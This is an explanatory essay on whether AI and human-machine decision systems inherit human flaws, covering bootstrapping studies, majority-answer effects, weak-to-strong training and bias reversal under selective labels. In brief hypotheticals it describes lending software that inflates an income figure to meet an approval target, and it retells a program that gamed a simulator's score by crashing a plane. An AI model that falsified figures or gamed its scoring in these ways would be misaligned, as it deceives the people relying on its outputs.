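# Whether AI systems inherit human flaws when human and machine decisions are blended

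## What is claimed, and what would count as inheriting a flaw

People and computer programs now share much work that people used to do alone. A lending program scores an application and a bank officer approves it. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, drafts a letter and a clerk edits it. Here, a "blended stream" is a series of decisions or texts in which some items come from people and some from machines, or in which both shape each item. Engineers also build most of these programs from records of what people have decided, written and approved, so human decisions shape the programs before anyone uses them.

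A common worry about blending human and machine decisions is that the result inherits the faults of both. Popular accounts focus on the human faults. The Christian Century's *The problem with artificial intelligence is us* carried a warning that AI trained on human behaviour will tend to "replicate our worst flaws". Helena Matute, an experimental psychologist, told Scientific American that "artificial intelligence inherits biases from humans", and she treated this as already known. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also consider the machine's faults, warning that a system joining a person to a program can foster "the worst of both worlds": the person slows the program down and their bias makes it less consistent, while the program's speed and rigidity leave the person little room for an informed judgement.

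### Three readings of the claim

Taken as a statement that someone could test, the claim has at least three readings:

1. Some flaws of each part show up in the joint output.
2. The joint output is worse than what the better part would have produced alone.
3. The joint output is worse than what either part would have produced alone.

These claims differ greatly in strength, and people can easily mistake an argument for the first for support for the third. Suppose, for example, that a bank has 100 old loan applications whose outcomes it knows. Working alone, its loan officer gets 75 right and its lending model gets 80 right. Both are right on 62, only the officer on 13, only the model on 18, and neither on 7.

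Now the officer and the model decide together, and any answer they share always stands. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a formal study of ways to combine human and machine judgements, calls this requirement Agreement. At this bank, it settles 69 cases, 62 correctly and 7 wrongly. The result then depends on how often the pair picks the right answer in the 31 cases where they disagree.

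| Disagreements settled correctly (of 31) | Correct joint decisions (of 100) | Against the officer alone (75) | Against the model alone (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 87 | better | better |
| 15 | 77 | better | worse |
| 10 | 72 | worse | worse |

The seven shared errors remain in every row. So the joint output contains flaws from both members even where the pair outperforms each of them, and the same evidence can support the first reading while refuting the third.

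The arithmetic also shows roughly how demanding the third reading is. If the pair settled its disagreements by tossing a coin, it would on average get half of the 31 right and score 77.5, midway between the officer and the model. To score below both, it has to do worse than the coin. Under the Agreement rule this holds for any numbers, because the midpoint between two scores is never below the lower one. A pair that does worse than either member alone must therefore resolve disagreements worse than chance, or break the rule by getting cases wrong that both members would have got right alone.

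### The opposing claim

Others hope that people and machines will correct each other. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), by the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, calls this the "Better Together Argument", which holds that humans and machines together make better decisions than humans alone. It assumes that more information is better than less. The paper's example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. The defendant objected that COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, used statistics about other people rather than data about him. The court answered that the score merely gave the sentencing judge "more complete information".

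Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, makes the bolder claim that using AI to augment people gives better results than either human or artificial intelligence working alone. Crootof and colleagues support this with the example of chess, where "centaur" teams of a person and a program for some time beat both people and programs playing alone. Pasquale's claim contradicts the second reading, but the Better Together Argument does not, because it only compares the pair with the unaided person.

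Solove and Matsumi reject the optimism for decisions that concern people's lives. Following the scholar Ben Green, they argue that policymakers who want both a program's consistency and a person's discretion rarely explain which should give way when the two conflict. They also argue that people overlook a program's errors, and often make the result less accurate when they depart from its output. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. In one experiment that Solove and Matsumi cite, participants received the warnings about COMPAS that the *Loomis* court had required, and the warnings had no significant effect on their decisions. A score also draws people's attention to what they can count. No score can settle how much reoffending should weigh in a sentence, but a judge who has one may think less about that than about whether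 the score is accurate.

Near its end, the essay says that "Awful humans produce awful results, whether alone or combined with a machine." This is the bluntest form of the inheritance claim, and it goes further than the essay's evidence. The evidence shows that pairings often fail, but it does not rule out a pairing that rescues a bad decider. A poor loan officer who adopted every answer of a good model would decide as well as the model does. Elsewhere the essay makes a more careful claim that is easier to defend, which is that machines can help human judgement but that this is far from certain.

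### Errors, vices and where they come from

An error is a judgement that misses the truth or the stated goal. Bias is error in the same direction each time. Noise is error that varies from case to case or judge to judge, and it averages out over many judgements. An officer who scores every self-employed applicant ten points too low is biased. If the officer instead scores applicants ten points too low on some days and ten too high on others, the scores are noisy.

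The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts the removal of noise among the main attractions of algorithms. Solove and Matsumi argue that removing it also has a drawback, because an inconsistent prejudice spares some of the people it could harm, whereas a program applies the same bias to everyone, at a scale no single person could reach. A system can therefore be more consistent than a person and still do more harm through the bias that remains.

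A vice is a standing disposition to act badly, such as dishonesty, flattery or prejudice. Having a vice is different from making an error. An honest, fair-minded loan officer will refuse some applicants who would have repaid, and a prejudiced one may happen to refuse someone who would have defaulted. When applied to a program, "vice" means only a steady pattern in its behaviour, without implying that it has an inner character.

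Inheritance occurs when a flaw in the source reappears in a system that learned from it or was combined with it. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) gives a medical example. Doctors have historically underdiagnosed heart disease in women, so a model trained on their records can make predictions that fit men better. The flaw may be smaller in the system than in the source, or larger, which is called amplification. von Felten uses "compound human-AI bias" to describe a biased person working with a biased program, and leaves open whether the two biases will strengthen or weaken each other.

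The opposite of the second and third readings is complementarity, in which the human and the machine together do better than either alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this "synergy" and uses "human augmentation" for a pair that merely does better than the human alone.

Some flaws in blended human and machine decisions are not inherited. Crootof and colleagues retell the story of a program that was supposed to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier with as little force as possible. It crashed the plane instead and received a perfect score, because the enormous force overflowed the simulator's memory and registered as a tiny one. The program had not learned this from a pilot. Other flaws arise from the combination of people and machines. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered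 the reactor core. Relying on the information they had, the staff took steps that uncovered the core. Crootof and colleagues count this as a failure of the whole system because it came from the interaction of operators, machinery and a poor interface.

To show inheritance, a researcher has to measure the flaw in both the person and the program, and needs some reason to think that the person's flaw produced the program's. If retraining the program on corrected records removed the flaw, that would be one such reason.

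### How human material gets into a language model

Engineers usually train a language model in stages. First, the model predicts each next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual fragment more probable. This rewards likeness to what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Next, engineers train the model on examples of good answers to requests, written by people or other models, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise continue with more questions. The last stage uses ratings or scored tasks. Raters choose the better of two answers, and engineers typically train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics or software, an automatic check can supply the score, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.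 Human flaws can enter at every stage, including the last, because people choose which tasks to score and what counts as success.

### One loan officer, followed through

The invented bank shows where else people and machines mix. Its officer marks down self-employed applicants by about the same amount each time. She is stricter on some days than others, for reasons unrelated to the files. When a quarterly target is close, she rounds incomes up, though she knows she should not.

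The bank fits its lending model to ten years of her decisions. The model can learn her treatment of the self-employed because it is a regular pattern. It can't learn her strict days, which follow no pattern in the application data. A model that predicts her approvals copies her, but if the bank has the model predict repayments instead, her bias reaches it mainly through her choice of who received a loan and so had the chance to repay.

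The bank also buys a language model to summarise applications. The model learned from text written by strangers, and if they tend to describe self-employed people as unreliable, its summaries may do the same, even though the officer did nothing to cause it. She and other staff then rate the summaries, and the supplier uses the ratings to train the model further. If she favours summaries that match her first impression, the training rewards agreement with her, whether or not that impression was sound.

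Then the loan officer and the lending model decide cases together, with its score on her screen. She may catch its mistakes, accept them, or overrule it when it was right. Later the bank lets the software complete applications by itself, and she instructs it to increase approvals by Friday. If the software then inflates an income figure, no person has entered a false number, and it is hard to say whose dishonesty it was. A year later, the bank retrains the lending model on its latest decisions. The officer made those decisions with the old model's scores in front of her, so some of the model's errors enter the new training data as human judgements.

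### When a faithful copy is the problem

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, doubts that harm would be avoided if the officer were a better person, or if the program served her real wishes and ignored her lapses. A program can behave well on material like its training data and badly elsewhere. Dai argues that people are probably similar, because their values formed in a narrow range of situations and their judgements outside that range may be close to random. He calls the resulting dangers "human safety problems". A perfectly obedient AI could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up with, or, while trying to help, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that is faithful to people may therefore be unsafe, and Dai wants designers to stop assuming that the people in the system are safe.

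Other safety researchers who debated this with Dai largely accepted the basic point but disagreed about its urgency. One replied that people can also reason explicitly, and that such reasoning has worked well far outside the environment humans evolved in. Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, but thought it often goes wrong before then. The philosophers Dale and Saad raise a similar worry in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They write that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it. "As easily" is a guess from that record, not a measured probability. Still, the worry identifies a limit on learning values from people that more accurate copying would not remove.

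### Which comparisons a test needs

A test of the second or third reading needs results for the human alone, the machine alone, and both together on the same cases. Leaving one out can change the conclusion. At the invented bank, a pair that makes 77 correct decisions gets two more right than the officer alone and three fewer than the model alone, so a study that never tested the model alone would report a success.

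*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a pooled analysis of experiments, found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation across 1,955 measured effects. Across the 171 effects that also covered the AI alone, pairs did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. On average, then, the Better Together Argument holds as Solove and Matsumi state it, but Pasquale's stronger claim fails. Neither figure shows that pairs do worse than both the person and the AI alone.

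The human baseline is also less solid than it looks. Crootof and colleagues list "skill fade", the decay of abilities that people hand over to automation, among the known problems of human oversight. A bank officer who has relied on a score for five years will probably do worse in an afternoon's test without it than she would have done before she started using it. Comparing the officer and score together against that test result makes the pair look better than it should.

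It can also be hard to tell which decisions were correct. The bank can check whether its borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. Some decisions have no correct answer to check against. Solove and Matsumi point out that a court can be right or wrong about guilt, while the proper length of a sentence depends on what one thinks punishment is for. A count of correct decisions can also hide a bias. If the pair's two extra correct decisions went to salaried applicants while its treatment of the self-employed got worse, accuracy and bias both rose.

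## Why a copy of human judgement can be more accurate than the people it copies

Because the invented bank's lending model copies its officer's bias against the self-employed but not her strict days, it can be more accurate than she is, even if it inherits that bias in full. Suppose she scores self-employed applicants out of 100 and her scores are on average 3 points too low. Around that average they scatter with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 4 points. Statisticians often measure accuracy by squaring each miss and averaging the squares, and the result splits into two parts:

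mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

The officer's mean squared error is the square of her bias plus the square of the noise's standard deviation, or 3² + 4² = 25. A model that gave every application her average score for that kind of case would keep the bias but remove the noise, leaving an error of 9. Taking square roots converts these errors back to points and shows that the typical miss falls from 5 to 3.

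A real copy does somewhat worse. If the bank fits ten weights to 100 past decisions, chance patterns in those decisions add roughly 16 × 10/100 = 1.6, for a total of 10.6. The copy may also lose useful information. The officer may rightly raise the score when an applicant mentions a newly signed contract, but the model treats the increase as noise if the contract isn't in the file.

The calculation also assumes that her lapses have nothing to do with what is in the file. In a 1971 paper on graduate admissions, the psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote that a model can extract the valid principles behind someone's decisions, provided that departures from them are not "systematically related to the variables the decision maker is considering" (quoted by the asset manager Alpha Architect, 2013). Suppose the officer is strictest on Mondays, and market traders, who work at weekends, mostly apply on Mondays.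 The model will then learn to mark traders down whichever day they apply.

### Models of clinicians, committees and loan officers

Psychologists tested this idea long before language models existed, using a method called judgemental bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. Without using the actual outcomes, a computer finds a weight for each piece of information so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the expert's forecasts.

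The best-known test is *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970). It covered 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings and measured how closely the ratings and the weighted sums each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

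The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the models scoring higher than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still scored higher in 79% of the comparisons.

Goldberg also showed algebraically when a copy should win. Let E be how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and S how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. Let G be the correlation between these two sums. C covers what both sums leave out: it is high if the psychologist departs from the weighted sum in ways that track the truth. Then:

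psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

model's accuracy = G × E

The model gains G × E × (1 − S) by applying the weights the same way every time, and it loses the term containing C. With Goldberg's averages for the typical psychologist (G = 0.68, E = 0.46, S = 0.77, C = 0.08), the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.045. The psychologists had some valid insight that a weighted sum could not express, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this insight raised it.

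If models are more accurate than people because they remove noise, a model of ratings that already have little noise should barely improve on them. Goldberg's results fit this. He averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, which removes most of the noise. The averaged ratings scored 0.35, and the model of them scored 0.33.

The same data show how much error the copies inherited. Bootstrapping raised the typical psychologist's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31, but the best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores reached 0.46. The remaining gap of 0.15, about five times the improvement, came from the psychologists' wrong weights, which the models copied. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the value of some information, a simulation of them will misuse it too.

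Correlation also can't detect a constant error, like the 3 points at the bank. If a psychologist rated every patient three steps too high, the correlation would be the same as it would be without the error. The studies therefore test whether people weigh information well and consistently, not whether their ratings are too high or too low overall.

Dawes's 1971 study, described again in his *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), is famous but offers weaker evidence. In 1969, faculty in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated how well graduate students admitted between 1964 and 1967 had done. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, while a model of the committee correlated 0.25. However, the committee's rating scale had changed, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's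 figure. A correlation from 23 people is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A copy of an expert's judgement can do worse than the expert because of how an engineer enters the data, even if the copy could otherwise have done at least as well. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Dawes reports that the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models of them 72%. But some ratios had a few extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat their officers.

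### How large the advantage is

Larger reviews suggest that models of people's judgements are modestly more accurate than the people themselves, though the advantage depends heavily on who is being copied. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined algebra with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping, which replaces people's judgements with a model of them, improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 task settings, most of them in laboratories. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, while the models averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts.

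Goldberg's equation can explain the difference between novices and experts. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts, so a weighted sum loses more when it copies an expert. The model's advantage was also smaller when people had to work out the facts of a case, perhaps because much of their skill lies in doing so. These figures come from the formula G × E, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases can establish how well a model predicts.

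*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks resembling real decisions and excludes studies in which people received feedback. Across 52 tasks and 1,110 models, the models' average gain in accuracy over the people they copied was 0.07, and the models did better in 42 of the tasks. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, though the margin of error for experts included zero.

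In that review, models of weather forecasters predicted temperature and rainfall no better than the forecasters did. In one study of clinicians who estimated people's IQ from the Rorschach inkblot test, the clinicians beat their models by 0.14 or more, while in another the models won by 0.05. For the bank, this means a model of a new recruit would probably be more accurate than the recruit, but a model of a good officer with 20 years' experience might not be more accurate than the officer.

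### What the expert contributes

Dawes argues that experts get too much credit when these results are explained as the model recovering the right principles, which the experts know but apply unevenly. If an expert's weights contained real skill, they should beat random weights. He and Bernard Corrigan tested this by generating 10,000 random models for each of five tasks. They fixed only the direction of each weight in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried weighting every piece of information equally.

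| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Experimental values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

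The models of people clearly beat random weights only in the last task, where participants learned an artificial rule with feedback after every trial. In the other four tasks, random weights did about as well or better, and equal weights beat both in all five. So most of the benefit of copying came from using any sensible rule consistently, and the weight people gave to each fact added little accuracy or reduced it.

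Experts are still needed to decide which facts are relevant and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and Dawes thinks people are good at this. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did when a statistical model combined them.

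A bank that knows which borrowers repaid would therefore do better to ask the officer what to look for and fit the weights to repayments than to copy her judgements. In Libby's bankruptcy task, models fitted to actual outcomes were right about 78% of the time, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly. Both were more accurate than the loan officers and the models that copied them. Bootstrapping makes most sense when the outcome can't be observed, but then nobody can check how much bias the copy has kept.

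### When a model learns from many people

A language model learns from many people, so it can also average out differences between them. An invented set of 100 yes/no questions shows the effect. On 80 of them, 80% of people give the right answer. The other 20 are misleading, and only 30% of people get them right. The average person scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 70.

A model that always gives the most common answer scores 80, because it gets all 80 ordinary questions right and misses all 20 misleading ones, on which most people are wrong. The average person scores 70, with 16 mistakes on the ordinary questions and 14 on the misleading ones. The model is therefore more accurate overall, but it gets none of the misleading questions right, while the average person gets 30% of them right.

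Those 20 mistakes are also harder to catch. If three people independently answer a misleading question, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them is right, and any disagreement might prompt someone to check. The model, asked three times, gives the same wrong answer each time. An organisation that replaces many people with one model can therefore make fewer errors but lose the disagreement that used to reveal some of them.

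Whether the model beats the average person depends on the mix of questions. If 60 of the 100 were misleading, the average person would score 50 and the model 40. Taking the most common answer improves accuracy on questions that most people get right and reduces it on those that most get wrong, so it works well in fields where the majority is usually right.

### Temperature and transcendence

A language model that learns from many people won't necessarily give their most common answer. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and if it imitated the people above perfectly, the probability of "yes" would match how often they say it. If software picked answers at random according to those probabilities, the model would score 70, like the average person.

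The gain comes from a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, it squares the probabilities. Answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 94% and 6%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%.

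| Temperature | 80 ordinary questions | 20 misleading questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 16% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 3% | 80% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Lowering the temperature removes scattered mistakes, but it also removes the minority's correct answers. By a temperature of 0.25, the total has stopped improving, and going lower only removes the last correct answers on the misleading questions.

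It is easier for a model to outperform the average person it learned from than to outperform all of them, which AI researchers call "transcendence". Goldberg's pooled ratings fell short of transcendence, scoring 0.35 when the best of the 29 psychologists scored 0.39. The best individual model scored 0.43, but it could be identified only by using the diagnoses, and Goldberg found no reliable way to pick out the best judge without them.

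Transcendence requires people to be right about different things. Suppose three specialists answer four-option questions, with a third of the questions in each specialist's field. Each is always right in their own field and guesses elsewhere, so each scores 50%. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the other two each have a one-in-four chance of guessing it. On average, the three therefore choose the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong answer about 17% of the time. A model that learns from all three and always picks their most likely answer scores 100%.

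Now suppose the two non-specialists share a misconception and always choose the same wrong answer instead of guessing. Each specialist scores 33%. The wrong answer gets two-thirds of the votes on every question, so the model scores zero. All the right answers are still in its training data, and the only change is that people now make the same mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to a chess model that learns from game records by predicting each player's next move. Suppose that in some position 60% of weak players find the sound move, and 5% make each of eight different blunders. A model that always plays the most likely move avoids all eight blunders, and if enough positions are like this, it will play better than any of the people it copied. But if 60% of the players make the same blunder in a position, the model will make it every time. The possible gain also shrinks as the players get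 better, because they make fewer scattered blunders for the model to avoid.

When a model answers in writing, software usually applies temperature to one fragment of text at a time, and the most likely wording may not express the most common view. Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer in six different wordings, used equally often, and 40% repeat one wrong stock phrase. The stock phrase is then the most likely single text, at 40% against 10% for each correct wording. A popular myth with a memorable wording can therefore be the most likely output even when most writers know it is false. One remedy is to generate many answers, group those that mean the same thing and take the answer given by the largest group.

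### When a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor

In the cases so far, a copy improves on its source by removing scatter. A model may also draw on knowledge that its source did not supply. When a capable model trains on labels from a less capable supervisor and outperforms that supervisor, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalisation. They study it because people may have to train systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. In experiments, a small model can stand in for the person.

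A language model trained on a wide range of text may already have learned a good deal about what makes borrowers repay. The labels then mainly have to indicate which question the model should answer, and they can do that even if some are wrong, as long as the errors don't form a pattern.

Suppose a trainee at the invented bank labels 1,000 old applications and gets 100 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a rule that correctly identifies who repays will agree with 90% of the labels, and no simple rule will agree with more. A model trained to find regularities in the labels is therefore likely to learn a rule close to the correct one, and its accuracy can be well above the trainee's 90%.

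If all 100 mistakes are refusals of self-employed people who would have repaid, the correct rule agrees with 90% of the labels, but a rule that also refuses these applicants agrees with all of them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it pushes the model towards the trainee's mistake. The trainee is equally accurate in both cases, so an engineer can't predict from accuracy alone how much of the trainee's error the model will inherit. Prejudice in recorded decisions usually takes the form of mistakes that follow group membership.

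A strong model can even copy the random mistakes. Goldberg's models had 11 weights and could not have memorised 861 ratings. Large neural networks have far more weights and can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, if they are trained long enough. Goldberg saw a mild version of this problem when he fitted the models to less data. In the group of 200 patients whom the psychologists judged most accurately, all 29 models beat the psychologists they copied when he fitted and tested them on the full group. When he fitted them on only 33 of the patients and tested them on the other 167, they won 62% of the comparisons.

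Engineers can stop training early or reward the model for keeping its confident answers when a label contradicts them. Either may preserve what the model had already learned about self-employed borrowers. But the model may also have learned something false from its earlier training text, and the same measures would then preserve that error even when the supervisor is right. An engineer can see from the labels that the model and supervisor disagree, but not which is wrong. To find out, the engineer needs some cases with known outcomes, such as loans that the bank made against the trainee's advice.

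## When a model trained on past decisions copies their prejudice and when it reverses it

The invented bank's officer holds self-employed applicants to a higher standard, so the few whose repayments the bank can observe are unusually strong. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A model learns from outcomes, but outcomes are known only for people whom somebody selected. Police find out whether a pedestrian carried a weapon only if they search, and a company finds out how well someone works only if it hires them.

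A model trained on such records can either copy or reverse the prejudice of whoever made the selections. Many people expect it to copy the prejudice, hence the slogan "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) finds mathematically that the slogan holds for some ways of training a model and fails for others. In one common case, the more prejudiced the person was against a group, the more favourably the model treats that group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

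### A prejudiced officer and three models

Their main example is a police officer who has stopped someone and must decide whether to search. He estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband, using some information that goes into the record, such as the person's age and the place and time of the stop, and some that doesn't, such as how the person behaves.

Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and each search costs him c. If he is prejudiced, he also gets an extra payoff, τ (the Greek letter tau), from searching a member of the group he disfavours. Let R be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. A search is worth making when the estimated chance plus τR is at least c, so he searches when:

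estimated chance of contraband ≥ c − τR

The officer judges each person's risk correctly but, out of prejudice, demands less evidence before searching members of one group. The standard for the other group is unchanged. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.

An engineer then trains a model on the records. The engineer can see the recorded details and each person's group, but not the officer's private impressions, and knows who carried contraband only among the people the officer searched.

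Suppose c is 30% and, in the disfavoured group, half the people have a 40% chance of carrying contraband and the other half have a 10% chance. The two halves' records look the same, so only the officer can tell them apart. An unprejudiced officer searches only the first half. A prejudiced officer with a τ of 25 percentage points has a bar of 5% for this group, so he searches everyone in it. What the model learns depends on what the engineer trains it to predict.

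| What the model predicts | Records used | Unprejudiced officer | Prejudiced officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person carried contraband | People searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether the officer searched the person | Everyone stopped | 50% | 100% |
| Whether the officer searched and found contraband | Everyone stopped | 20% | 25% |

The first model rates the group as less risky when it learns from the prejudiced officer. The other two rate it as more likely to deserve a search.

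Now suppose the favoured group has the same mix of people. The prejudiced officer keeps his search threshold at 30% for them and searches only the riskier half, so the first model learns a rate of 40%. It scores the favoured group at 40% and the disfavoured group at 25%, although the groups are identical.

### Why the predictions move in opposite directions

Rambachan and Roth prove the reversal in their Theorem 1. Among people with the same recorded details, each person's risk is the average plus or minus an amount that only the officer knows, and he searches everyone whose risk is above his threshold. When prejudice lowers the threshold, everyone he adds is less risky than the people he was already searching. The average risk among those he searches, which is what the model predicts, therefore falls or stays the same.

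This also explains why the unprejudiced officer's records distort the model's estimates. He skips low-risk people for reasons the file doesn't record, so the model overestimates the risk of anyone who resembles the people he searched. In the example, the group's true average is 25%. The prejudiced officer searches everyone, so his records don't cause this distortion.

Theorem 2 covers a model that predicts the officer's decision. Its proof is that lowering the bar for a search adds people to the searched group and removes no one, so the share of people searched cannot fall. A third theorem applies the same reasoning to a model that counts everyone the officer didn't search as having carried nothing, since extra searches can add discoveries but not remove any.

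A model inherits prejudice that changes the labels it learns to predict, but it can reverse prejudice that changes only which people are in the training data. Reversal also depends on the officer having useful private information. Without it, people with the same record would have the same average risk whether or not he searched them, so searching more of them would not change what the model learned.

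### When prejudice leaves fewer records

A police officer who is prejudiced against a group creates extra records about it, whereas a prejudiced lender creates fewer. Rambachan and Roth show that a model trained on the records reverses the prejudice in both cases.

Suppose half the bank's self-employed applicants repay with probability 90% and half with probability 60%, and only the loan officer can tell which is which. If she requires at least a 50% chance of repayment, she lends to all of them, and a model trained on her loans to predict repayment learns the true average of 75%. If she raises the requirement to 80% for this group, she lends only to the better half, and the model learns 90%. For a model trained to predict her approvals, the same change lowers the predicted approval rate from 100% to 50%.

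Here the reversal makes the model less accurate. If the bank lends to every self-employed applicant because of the 90% figure, it expects 10 defaults in 100 loans and gets 25. The model is statistically biased in the applicants' favour. The reversal can also hurt a group that an officer tries to help. If she lowers her standard for the group, she lends to some weaker applicants, and a model trained on the results will rate the whole group lower.

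Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared two models that a firm could use to hire from a disfavoured group. One predicts who is qualified, using data on the people whom an earlier decision-maker accepted, and the other copies that person's decisions. In his formal analysis, the first model earns the firm more when past prejudice is below a certain level, and the second earns more when it is above that level. The loan example suggests that this is because harsher selection leaves a more exceptional group of accepted people, so a model trained on their outcomes overrates everyone else by more. Profit is a narrow measure of success, though, since a firm that copies the old decisions still turns away qualified people because of someone else's prejudice.

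### How far the reversal goes

Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on the searches of prejudiced and unprejudiced officers, without claiming that a reversed rule is fair. In their analysis, the officer's prejudice does not change how the rule treats the favoured group, so if a model trained on a prejudiced officer's searches is unfair to the disfavoured group, a model trained on an unprejudiced officer's searches is at least as unfair.

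Both rules can give bad results, as the invented numbers show. Suppose a police force searches anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. If it uses the model trained on the unprejudiced officer's records, it searches the whole disfavoured group, including the low-risk half whom he left alone. With the model trained on the prejudiced officer's records, it searches nobody in that group and everybody in the other, even though the two groups are identical.

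The theorems also assume that the outcome is measured without bias. Police violate that assumption if they plant evidence on members of one group or ignore what they find on members of another. So does a bank that forgives some customers' late payments but records other customers' late payments as defaults. The theorems cover only prejudice that consists of applying a different threshold to one group. An officer who relies on a stereotype, or who is worse at reading people from one group, may leave a different pattern in the data. The results still hold if the officer's judgement is randomly inconsistent, at least under the conditions that Rambachan and Roth set.

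Hiding group membership from the model may not help. The results stay the same if the other details about a person reveal their group perfectly. If those details reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can widen or narrow, so in some cases a model that uses race may discriminate less than one that doesn't.

Rambachan and Roth looked for the reversal in real records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. The records covered over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the searches, because those had known results, and trained a model on part of them to estimate the chance of finding contraband. This model could use the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, which stood in for private information.

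They then used its estimates to simulate officers with different levels of prejudice. Each simulated officer searched half of the people in the remaining data, but Black people made up anywhere from 80% to 95% of those searched. They trained new models on the simulated records, without the stated reasons. As prejudice rose, the model that predicted contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population, while the models that predicted who got searched, and who got searched and caught, placed more.

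The simulation shows that the reversal can still happen with messy details and limited data. The simulated officers followed the bar-shifting rule by design, so the result isn't evidence of how New York's police behaved. The main open question about applying the theorems is whether real prejudice takes that form.

### When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in

Even if records cover everyone, a model can go wrong by predicting something other than what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help managing their illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the theory that sicker patients cost more.

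The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were higher than 97% of all scores. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, averaging 4.8 against 3.8. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the software rated the two groups as equally needy.

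Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients on average (1.90 and 1.20), but their average costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 and $7,540). Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated how much sicker the Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

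The software inherited the effects of unequal access to care, which had many causes. This could happen without a prejudiced officer's decisions to copy, and a developer could have reproduced those effects without ill will by choosing a convenient measure. Selective labels were not the problem here, because the hospital had cost data for patients whether or not they joined the programme.

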